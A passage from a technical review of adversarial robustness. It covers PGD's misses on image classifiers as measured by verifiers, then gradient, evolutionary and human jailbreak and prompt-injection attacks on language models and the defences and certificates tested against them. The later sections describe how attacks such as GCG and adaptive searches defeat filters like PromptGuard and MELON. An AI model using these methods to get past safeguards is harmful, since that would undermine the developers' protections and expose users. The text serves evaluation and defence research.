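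| PGD, 0.1 | 4.02% | 9.03% | 9.74% | 15.41% | 12% |

(The 9.74% comes from the 2019 revision of the paper. The first version gave 9.68%.)

The last column leaves out images that the network misclassifies without any perturbation, since they need no attack. In the first row, the exact error covers 438 images, including 189 that the network misclassified without perturbation. PGD found adversarial examples for 222 of the other 249 and missed 27, or 11%. In the fourth row, PGD missed 976 out of 2,285.

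The 27 misses change the first network's robust accuracy by only 0.27 percentage points, and 99.7% of the 9,589 images that survived PGD are safe. For the fourth network, at ε = 0.4, about one in six of the 6,078 surviving images can be broken, so assuming that an image is robust because it survived PGD would often be wrong.

Each certified network was trained for the ε at which it was tested, so the table can't separate the effect of a larger perturbation set from that of different training. Tjeng and colleagues say that PGD starts from a random valid point in the ball, but they don't give the step size or number of steps for the evaluation, so some of the misses may be due to those settings.

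PGD's misses cluster where the nearest adversarial input is only just within ε. Tjeng and colleagues measured this on the four certified networks by sorting the breakable images by their distance to the nearest adversarial input, in bins 0.01 wide, and running PGD from one random start on each. Their explanation is that PGD can probably reach an adversarial input from much of the ball when the nearest one lies well inside it, but from very few starting points when the nearest one lies just inside the edge.

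An evaluator can use this pattern to decide which images to test further. If an image survives PGD at ε = 0.1 but breaks at 0.11, its nearest known adversarial input is just outside the 0.1 ball, and a closer one may be just inside. The success at 0.11 doesn't prove that the image can be broken at 0.1, but it is a reason to try more restarts or a verifier on it.

### Broken, certified and undecided images

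When the verifier runs out of time on some images, the result is a range instead of a single number. Two more of the networks that Tjeng and colleagues tested show how much these ranges can differ. Each was tested on the same 10,000 images, with a limit of 20 minutes per image.

| Network | Broken | Certified | Undecided | Adversarial error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger convolutional, ε = 0.3 | 2,412 | 7,581 | 7 | 24.12% to 24.19% |
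| One hidden layer, ε = 0.1 | 1,436 | 6,919 | 1,645 | 14.36% to 30.81% |

For the first network, an evaluator can claim that the adversarial error on this test set is 24%, to the nearest percentage point. Settling the last seven images could add at most 0.07 points, but the error on new digits is uncertain by about 0.8 points either way, if the test images are a random sample of digits. The evaluator still can't call any of those seven images robust or broken.

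For the second network, the evaluator can claim that at least 14.36% of the images are breakable and at least 69.19% are safe. These bounds show that robust accuracy is above 65% and below 90%, but not whether it is above 80%.

The undecided images aren't a random sample, because they are the ones for which the searches found neither an adversarial input nor a proof that none exists. It is therefore wrong to drop them and report that 17.2% of the rest were broken. It is also wrong to treat the midpoint of the bracket, 22.6%, as the best estimate, because there is no reason to assume that the undecided images are equally likely to be robust or not.

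Combining verifiers can narrow the bracket. A different verifier, from the researchers who trained the second network, had certified 372 of the images on which Tjeng and colleagues' verifier ran out of time. Alone, it gave a worse upper bound, 34.77%. But a certificate from either verifier is valid, so certificates can be pooled image by image, as attacks can. Pooling leaves 1,273 images undecided and lowers the upper bound to 27.09%.

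Tjeng and colleagues also tried making the network easier to verify. They set the smallest 80% of the weights in its first layer and the smallest 25% in its second layer to zero and rescaled the rest. The ordinary error rose only from 4.18% to 4.22%, while the bracket shrank to between 15.03% and 18.26%. The smaller bracket applies only to the new network, so it helps an evaluator a lot if they can deploy that network, but not if they have to report on the original.

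Undecided images can also make it impossible to rank two networks. Tjeng and colleagues adversarially trained a network with the same architecture as the four certified ones. At ε = 0.1, PGD found an error of 4.10% for this network and 4.11% for the certified network, a difference of one image. The certified network's exact error is 4.38%, while the adversarially trained network's is somewhere between 4.21% and 7.21%, so the adversarially trained network may be slightly more robust than the certified one or much less robust.

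### What a better gradient attack recovers

Lee and Chandrakasan asked how many of PGD's misses come from the faults they had found in it, such as vanishing loss and kinks in the network. They compared ordinary PGD, a repaired version and a verifier on four networks with certified training. Both attacks used five random starts. The table gives robust accuracy, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

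| Network and ε | PGD | Repaired PGD | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small, 0.4 | 54.96% | 54.09% | 52.40%, exact |
| MNIST, larger, 0.3 | 78.96% | 77.35% | at least 75.81% |
| CIFAR-10, small, 2/255 | 51.76% | 51.18% | at least 49.80% |
| CIFAR-10, residual, 8/255 | 23.49% | 22.86% | at least 22.40% |

On the first network, the repairs recovered about a third of PGD's misses and left a gap of 1.69 points. The second network is the one with seven undecided images, so its true robust accuracy is at most 75.88%. PGD missed at least 308 images per 10,000 on that network, and the repaired attack still missed at least 147. On the residual network, the repaired attack missed at most 46 per 10,000, because the robust accuracy it measured is only 0.46 points above the certified accuracy.

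The first row also helps to interpret Tjeng and colleagues' worst result. Lee and Chandrakasan trained their own network with the same architecture, code and ε of 0.4. The two networks were about equally robust, with exact accuracies of 52.40% and 51.02%, yet PGD overestimated robust accuracy by 2.56 points in Lee and Chandrakasan's study and by 9.76 in Tjeng and colleagues'. The networks are not identical, but the attacks probably account for most of the difference. The 43% miss rate therefore probably reflects one particular PGD attack rather than a limit on what PGD can find.

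### The nearest adversarial input

An evaluator can also ask how far away the nearest adversarial input is, and whether a gradient attack finds it. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) measured this distance with the verifier Reluplex. They started with an adversarial input from a gradient attack and used it to check whether a closer one existed. Each check narrowed the range of possible distances, and they stopped when the range was less than 0.001 wide.

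Carlini and colleagues used the Carlini–Wagner attack rather than PGD. This attack uses gradients to minimize the distance to the original image plus a penalty for not reaching a chosen wrong class, without confining the search to a fixed ball. Their network had only three layers of 24 hidden units but classified 97% of MNIST digits correctly. They took ten images and aimed at each of the nine wrong classes, then repeated these 90 searches on an adversarially trained copy of the network.

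For ℓ∞ distance, the verifier finished 38 of the 90 searches on the ordinary network. The attack's adversarial inputs were 0.042 away on average, and the nearest adversarial inputs were 0.038 away. On the adversarially trained copy, the verifier finished 81 searches, and the average distances were 0.211 for the attack's inputs and 0.193 for the nearest ones. On both networks, the nearest input was on average about 12% closer than the attack's.

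In many searches, the error was well above the average, and the nearest adversarial input was 30% or 40% closer than the best one the attack had found. If the attack did badly on an image for one wrong class, it often did badly for others too. For one image of a 9 on the adversarially trained network, the nearest inputs were between 21% and 47% closer than those the attack found. Aiming at more classes therefore doesn't give an attack independent chances of success.

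Carlini and colleagues traced the worst cases to the first few steps, in which the gradient led away from the nearest adversarial input and towards a worse local optimum. When they moved the starting point slightly from the original image towards that input, gradient descent found it. Random moves before the descent did not help significantly, because they rarely produced a suitable starting point.

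An error in the distance an attack reports makes an evaluation wrong only when ε falls between the true distance and the reported one. If the nearest adversarial input is at 0.038 and the attack finds one at 0.042, the evaluation is wrong only for ε between those values. If the distances are 0.06 and 0.10, that range is ten times as wide. This fits the finding of Tjeng and colleagues that the adversarial inputs PGD misses tend to lie just inside ε, though the two studies used different attacks.

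Carlini and colleagues took their averages as support for the conjecture of Mądry and colleagues that first-order attacks are close to universal. The averages bear more directly on the worry that adversarial training may only make adversarial inputs harder for the attack used in training to find. If so, the attack should have overshot the true minimum distance by more on the adversarially trained copy, but it did not. On the 35 searches that the verifier finished for both networks, adversarial training raised the average distance to the nearest adversarial input from 0.039 to 0.165, though it reduced the distance in 7 of them.

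### Searching over ReLU states

If the remaining misses come from starting in the wrong place, an attack might do better to search over which ReLUs are on or off instead of searching over images. Once those states are fixed, a linear program finds the worst perturbation exactly. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) built such an attack in *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks* and ran it on images that no existing attack could break and no verifier could certify.

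The attack first runs PGD from many random points and keeps the failed attempts where the network is still right but only by a small margin. It then runs two searches in parallel.

One attack works from the top down. It tries every combination of active and inactive states for a few ReLUs and, as in branch and bound, discards each combination whose lower bound on the margin is positive. It samples from the rest, favouring those with the most negative bounds, and fixes more ReLUs in the combinations it picks. A verifier usually works on the region with the worst bound, which makes its search wide and shallow. The attack needs only one adversarial input, not a proof about every region, so it tries to go deep quickly. Once enough ReLUs are fixed, a mixed-integer solver can handle the small problem that remains.

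The other search works from the bottom up. It starts from one of PGD's near misses, keeps most of its ReLU states fixed, and uses a solver to find the best combination of the rest.

The running example shows why this can work. A PGD run that ends at δ = −1 has only unit D on. If the search keeps the other units' states fixed and lets unit A's state change, it reaches the piece between 0.099 and 0.1, where A and D are both on and the loss climbs to 6. The spike is more than half the interval away from where PGD stopped, but the two points differ in the state of only one ReLU.

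Zhang and colleagues report that the attack found adversarial inputs where attacks on the image itself had failed, including strong ones such as AutoAttack. It was about ten times faster than solving the whole problem with a general mixed-integer solver, though still much slower than PGD. They later built it into α,β-CROWN. The result shows that strong gradient attacks miss adversarial inputs on networks a verifier can nearly handle, but it doesn't measure how often, because the test images were chosen for being hard. A failed run of this attack doesn't certify robustness either, because the search could in principle visit every combination but has to stop long before that on networks with thousands of ReLUs.

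### Two public networks under years of attack

Nobody has computed the exact robust accuracy of the networks that Mądry and colleagues released, but many people have tried to lower the estimates. Their paper estimated it at 89.3% for MNIST at ε = 0.3 and 45.8% for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. Two public leaderboards, *mnist challenge* and *cifar10 challenge*, then recorded the results of other attacks.

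| Network | Attack | Date | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | FGSM | November 2017 | 96.36% |
| MNIST | PGD, 100 steps | November 2017 | 92.52% |
| MNIST | PGD, 100 steps, 50 restarts | November 2017 | 89.62% |
| MNIST | entry by Samarth Gupta | May 2018 | 88.85% |
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM | December 2017 | 55.55% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD, 20 steps | December 2017 | 47.04% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD, 20 steps, 10 restarts | August 2018 | 45.21% |
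| CIFAR-10 | Distributionally Adversarial Attack | August 2018 | 44.71% |

The leaderboards start with accuracies slightly above the paper's. On MNIST, the network kept 89.62% accuracy against PGD with 50 restarts, while the paper reported 89.3% with 20. More restarts of the same attack should not do noticeably worse on the same network, so either the weights or the settings probably differed.

Most of the decline came from restarts, which lowered the MNIST figure by 2.9 points and the CIFAR-10 figure by 1.8. The new attacks in the table lowered them by another 0.8 and 0.5. The interval attack described earlier reduced accuracy on the MNIST network to roughly 88.4%, and AutoAttack later reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 44.0%. The paper's estimates therefore fell by about one point on MNIST and two on CIFAR-10, over several years and under quite different kinds of attack.

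This is a good record for PGD with restarts, given that many defences from the same period lost nearly all their claimed robustness within months. It is also better evidence than agreement among restarts, because the later attacks don't fail in all the same ways as PGD. But a leaderboard that no longer changes shows only that people have stopped finding stronger attacks or stopped looking for them. The true figure could be lower, and nobody has bounded by how much.

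### Whether the misses stay small on larger networks

In all five cases that Tjeng and colleagues solved, the exact error was closer to PGD's figure than to the best previous certificate. At ε = 0.1, it lay 16% of the way from PGD's figure to the certificate on the certified network and 11% on the PGD-trained one. At ε = 0.4, it lay 42% of the way. An evaluator who has no time to narrow a wide gap between the two therefore has some reason to expect the exact error to be closer to PGD's figure. This is less likely for large ε and depends on how loose the certificate is, so a figure from 2017 can't be applied to a modern verifier.

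Exact answers are available only for networks that a verifier can finish checking, and those may also be the networks on which PGD does well. On the certified network at ε = 0.1, an average of only 121 of the 4,804 ReLUs could switch within the ball. The loss there has few kinks, which probably leaves few places for an attack to get stuck. The adversarially trained network with the same architecture had 546 such ReLUs and took almost 40 times as long to verify on average.

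On the network with one hidden layer, the verifier left 1,645 images undecided. It found 1,018 breakable images among those the network had classified correctly. PGD had missed 285 of them, or 28%, more than twice the rate on either solved network at the same ε. Any breakable images among the undecided ones would be further misses, since an image that PGD had broken would not be undecided.

The adversarially trained convolutional network is closer to what evaluators usually meet, because it was trained to resist PGD, not to be easy to certify. Its training did penalize large weights, which tends to help a verifier. PGD missed 11 of the 325 images known to be breakable, or 3%. If all 300 undecided images were breakable too, it missed 311 of 625, or 50%, so even for a small MNIST network the miss rate could be anywhere between 3% and 50%.

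Faster verifiers can handle larger networks than before, but network size still limits them. Croce and Hein wrote in 2018 that mixed-integer methods for finding the nearest adversarial input do not scale to large networks. The 2025 competition's vision transformer set left out every image that PGD could break. α,β-CROWN found no adversarial inputs in that set, so PGD had no misses among the images that the verifier could decide. But it could not decide 75 of the 200 images, even though those networks are tiny. The large image classifiers that people deploy usually have no certificate at a useful ε, and PGD's miss rate on them is unknown.

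## Gradient attacks on language models

Gradient attacks are less reliable on language models than on image classifiers, and people who write prompts by hand still find failures that automated attacks miss. A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and predicts the next one. Evaluators worry mostly about jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, a user gets the model to produce content its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in an email or web page that the model reads while working for somebody else.

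Most gradient attacks pick a target output and search for extra tokens that make the model produce it. They lower the loss on the target rather than raise the loss on a correct answer, so the best loss an attack finds is an upper bound on the true minimum instead of a lower bound on the true maximum.

### What a gradient measures in text

An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter, but can only replace a token with a different one. With 20 free tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, the perturbation set contains 50,000²⁰ (about 10⁹⁴) strings, with no inputs in between.

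A gradient still exists because the model first looks up each token in a table of embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. This is equivalent to multiplying the table by a "one-hot" vector, which has a 1 in that token's place and zeros elsewhere. Multiplication has a derivative, so backpropagation gives a slope for every vocabulary entry at every position. Replacing a token with slope g_a by one with slope g_b changes the loss by an estimated g_b − g_a. *HotFlip* (2017) used such estimates to choose swaps in attacks on text classifiers.

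With 20 token positions and a vocabulary of 50,000, an attacker can use one gradient to estimate the effects of a million single-token swaps and rank them. The attacker can add up the estimates for several swaps, but the sum doesn't account for how the new tokens affect each other.

Even for one swap, the estimate can be far off. PGD takes short steps, over which the slope stays roughly right. A swap has a fixed length, so the estimate extends the slope all the way to the new token. Suppose the running example had only four allowed inputs, at δ = −1, 0, 0.1 and 1, and the attacker wanted to raise the loss starting from 0. The slope there is −0.5:

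| Swap from 0 to | Estimated loss | True loss |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.55 | 1.55 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 6 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 1.45 |

An attack that trusted the ranking would move to −1. One that ran the model on all three candidates would find the spike.

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a widely used attack from 2023, compromises between the two. It uses the gradient to make a shortlist of swaps, runs the model on a random sample from the list, and keeps the best. The sampling is necessary because the gradient is "by no means an accurate estimation" of the loss after a swap, according to *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling* (2024). A standard run tests 512 candidates in each of 500 steps, for a total of 256,000 strings, or about one in every 10⁸⁹ strings in the perturbation set.

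Because the inputs are discrete, an evaluator can search a small enough perturbation set completely. If the adversary may replace only one of the 20 tokens, a million runs of the model give the exact worst case. With two replacements, the search takes about 500 billion runs.

### Searching over embeddings instead of tokens

An attacker can avoid the discrete search by running PGD on the embeddings and letting them take any values in a continuous region. Such a region contains vectors that no text produces, so the two kinds of search support different conclusions:

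| Search over | If it succeeds | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | a text that breaks the model exists | this search found no such text; one may exist |
| Embeddings | a vector input that breaks the model exists, perhaps matching no text | some evidence of robustness, if the gradients are sound, but no proof |

A failed search over embeddings is more informative than a failed search over tokens, because the search is easier and the region can include every token's embedding. A certificate over such a region would also cover every string of tokens. A successful search over embeddings is harder to use, because replacing each vector with the nearest real token often destroys the effect. *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient* suggests that the difference between continuous and discrete solutions is larger in very large models.

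*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) compared text attacks with a continuous attack. The text attacks changed up to 30 tokens to try to make Vicuna, a chatbot tuned to avoid toxic output, produce chosen toxic words. ARCA, which replaces tokens one at a time, succeeded in at most 8% of cases, and GBDA, which optimizes a continuous relaxation of the text, in at most 1%.

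They then attacked models that also accept images, which an encoder turns into vectors that the language model processes much like embeddings. PGD on the pixels succeeded every time, including on a system that used Vicuna with its weights unchanged. An attacker can send such an image, so the attack is practical against those systems. For a text-only model, it shows only that some input vectors produce harmful output.

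Carlini and colleagues conjectured that better text attacks would succeed too, and later work supports them. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* reports that a stronger token attack, I²-GCG, left Vicuna refusing none of 50 harmful requests. (The test counted any reply without the usual phrases of refusal as a success, so some of those replies may have been harmless.)

### Tests with known solutions

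Carlini and colleagues built problems with known solutions to check whether the text attacks were too weak to test Vicuna's robustness. Zimmermann and colleagues used a similar approach when they planted adversarial examples in image classifiers.

Carlini and colleagues used GPT-2, a small, older language model. They put many different token sequences in front of a Wikipedia passage and recorded what the model wrote next. Where they couldn't try every sequence, they sampled a million. Some passages lead to the same next word almost regardless of what comes before, as a famous person's first name leads to the surname, but occasionally an unusual opening changes the result. They chose one of these rare outputs, with a probability of about one in a million, and tested whether each attack could find any opening that produced it. They knew a solution existed because brute force had already found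 one.

| Attack | Solved with the original number of tokens | Solved with ten times as many |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 100% | 100% |
| ARCA | 11.1% | 30.6% |
| GBDA | 3.1% | 9.5% |

ARCA missed 89% of the solvable cases. On the MNIST networks with exact answers, PGD missed between 11% and 43% of the breakable images. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because Carlini and colleagues deliberately chose rare targets and the attacks had been built for an easier task. But even at a success rate of one in a million, blind sampling would have a 95% chance of success within about three million tries. An attack that fails this test can't support a claim that a larger model is robust.

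Newer attacks do badly on a similar test. In *Claudini* (2026), attacks had a fixed amount of computation to choose 15 input tokens that would make a model output ten random tokens. A low loss is possible because the input has room for an instruction to repeat the target. On one seven-billion-parameter model, the strongest of 33 published attacks left an average loss of 4.02 on new targets, and automatic tuning of published attacks reduced this only to 2.45.

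AI coding agents then rewrote the attacks over about 100 experiments. The best attack from Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.26. Another agent noticed that it could start the search with the target already in the input, which gave 0.04. *Claudini* excludes this shortcut from its comparison of attacks, but the 0.04 result shows that solutions near zero existed where the published attacks had stopped at 4.02. The successful agents mostly recombined and tuned existing methods, so much of the original failure came from poor settings rather than a limit on gradient search.

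Researchers disagree about how much the gradient contributes. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* tested I²-GCG on an eight-billion-parameter model behind a filter that rejects improbable text. The attack succeeded on 88.0% of requests in 100 steps when it chose candidate swaps without gradients, and on 42.7% when it chose them with gradients. But the three runs with gradients had success rates of 42%, 82% and 4%, so the size of the difference is very uncertain. The best attack in *Claudini* uses gradients, through a continuous relaxation. An evaluator should therefore try attacks with and without gradients.

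### Adaptive search and human attackers

Many published defences for language models have been tested only against a fixed list of old attack prompts, or against a generic attack with little computation. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve of these defences with methods adapted to each one. In the original evaluations, attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

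Nasr and colleagues used four methods: gradient search, reinforcement learning, an evolutionary search in which a language model rewrites attack texts using feedback on earlier ones, and a public competition with over 500 participants. The table gives success rates for prompt injections against two models, with the evolutionary search limited to 800 queries per scenario. Spotlighting marks the trusted text, PromptGuard and PIGuard are separate classifiers that check for injections, and MELON reruns the model without the user's request to check whether it still takes the same actions.

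| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so it could not be used to measure how much any defence helped on that model. PIGuard was the most robust defence on Gemini, but the model completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with it, compared with 74% without it.

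Nasr and colleagues ran gradient search against one defence, an optimized instruction meant to block jailbreaks. Gradient search succeeded 96% of the time and reinforcement learning 98%. They call current gradient attacks unreliable and generally recommend methods that work on the text directly, but they didn't test gradient search against the other eleven defences.

One of those eleven was Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection. The evolutionary search succeeded against it 96% of the time in tasks where the model acts as an agent. *Claudini* attacked the same model on a task that is easier to score, making it output one fixed word. The best tuned version of a published attack succeeded in 82% of cases, and the best agent-designed attacks succeeded in all 50. Gradient search can evidently work well against a large model when the target is fixed and the attack is well tuned.

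The human attackers did best. On 29 scenarios that people and the evolutionary search both attempted, the search succeeded in 69%, while at least one person succeeded in every one. The comparison favours the people, because up to several hundred of them tried each scenario while the search had a single run without restarts. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two had lower success rates than the search.

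These results are the opposite of those for images, where PGD finds adversarial examples far better than people do. A likely reason is that a person or a language model can rewrite a whole message at once and keep it coherent, whereas a gradient ranks changes to one token at a time. A readable request can be many token swaps away from a gradient search's starting text, with no improvement along the way.

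### When harm has no fixed loss

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that research on language models often lacks both a clear loss and a clear perturbation set, which makes its problems harder to define, solve and evaluate than robustness to small image changes.

Nobody has a formula for "harmful output", so attacks optimize a substitute, such as the probability that the reply begins by agreeing to the request. A model can agree and then write something useless, so a low loss doesn't prove that the reply is harmful. Evaluators often use a second language model to judge the replies, but that judge makes mistakes and an attack can fool it. Nasr and colleagues saw a related problem when their reinforcement-learning attack raised its score against one defence by repeating a string many times, so they checked their successful attacks by hand.

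The perturbation set is just as unclear. For an image, a small ball makes sense because the correct label stays the same inside it. For a language model, the developer wants to prevent certain replies whatever the prompt, so any text is an allowed input. Some successful attacks are then trivial, such as supplying harmful text and asking the model to repeat it. Rando and colleagues also describe discrete optimization over such inputs as close to random search, but the results in *Claudini* suggest that this is too pessimistic for well-tuned attacks.

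One objection to this argument is that preventing jailbreaks might be easier than classifying images, since the model only has to avoid certain outputs and need not be right about everything else. Rando and colleagues answer that an attacker can split a harmful question into innocent-looking parts. Another objection is that newer models are harder to attack. They accept that this may be true of average attacks but see little improvement in the worst case.

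Rando and colleagues' argument is strongest for jailbreaks. But prompt injections often have a clear success criterion, such as whether the model sent an email. If an evaluator also fixes where the adversary can insert text and how many tokens it may contain, the worst case is as well defined as it is for an image, though finding it by brute force would take far too much computation. Rando and colleagues themselves recommend narrow, formal problems of this kind for scientific work.

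### Certificates for language models

Most existing certificates concern such narrow problems. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* certifies safety detectors, which decide whether a prompt is harmful. It uses randomized smoothing with random changes to tokens in place of Gaussian noise.

In the simplest version, the smoothed detector hides each token with probability β and averages the base detector's verdict, from 0 for harmless to 1 for harmful, over many random choices. Let p be the average on the original prompt. If an adversary replaces d tokens, then with probability β^d all of them are hidden, and the detector sees exactly what it would have seen before. The other cases contributed at most 1 − β^d to the original average, so the new average is at least

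p − (1 − β^d).

This bound holds for any detector, but it shrinks quickly as more tokens are replaced. Suppose the detector flags a prompt when the average is above one half, and p is 1, the best possible value. With β = 0.9, the certificate covers six replaced tokens, and the detector receives only a tenth of the prompt. To cover 20 tokens, β must be about 0.966, which leaves one token in 29 visible.

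For the same p, replacing tokens with random ones gives a certificate at least as good as hiding them. With random replacement, the average certified radius was 2.02 tokens for a detector built on GPT-4o, and 6.41 tokens for one built on Llama-3-8B when the adversary could replace tokens only in a suffix. Both are well below the 20 tokens that attacks commonly use.

Attacks can also leave worst-case robustness uncertain. With a 20-token suffix, I²-GCG reduced nearly every tested defence without randomness to 0% robustness, but randomized defences seemed to keep between 62% and 88%. The paper attributes these higher figures to randomness obstructing the search, since 20 tokens are enough to change what a request means. This also limits any certificate, because a good detector should change its verdict when the allowed change turns a harmful request into a harmless one.

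Certificates for a model's replies require more assumptions. SmoothLLM is a defence that randomly alters characters in several copies of a prompt and takes a majority vote. It came with the first formal certificate against jailbreaks, which assumes that an attack always fails once a certain number of its characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) assumes only that the attack fails with high probability, and estimates that probability from data. This is more realistic, but the certificate still covers only attacks that behave as assumed, and an evaluator cannot check whether undiscovered attacks do.

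Other certificates use different perturbation sets. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *CluCERT*, certify predictions against changes that preserve meaning, such as synonym swaps. They criticize earlier certificates for loose bounds and for the computation needed to run the model on many altered copies of the input, and report improvements on both. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) gives guarantees for random rewordings, which are useful for ordinary users' varied phrasing but don't cover an adversary who picks the worst rewording. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) certifies generated text, including an agent's tool calls, against tampering with the training data. Because its adversary doesn't change the prompt, even a perfect certificate of this kind wouldn't rule out a successful jailbreak.
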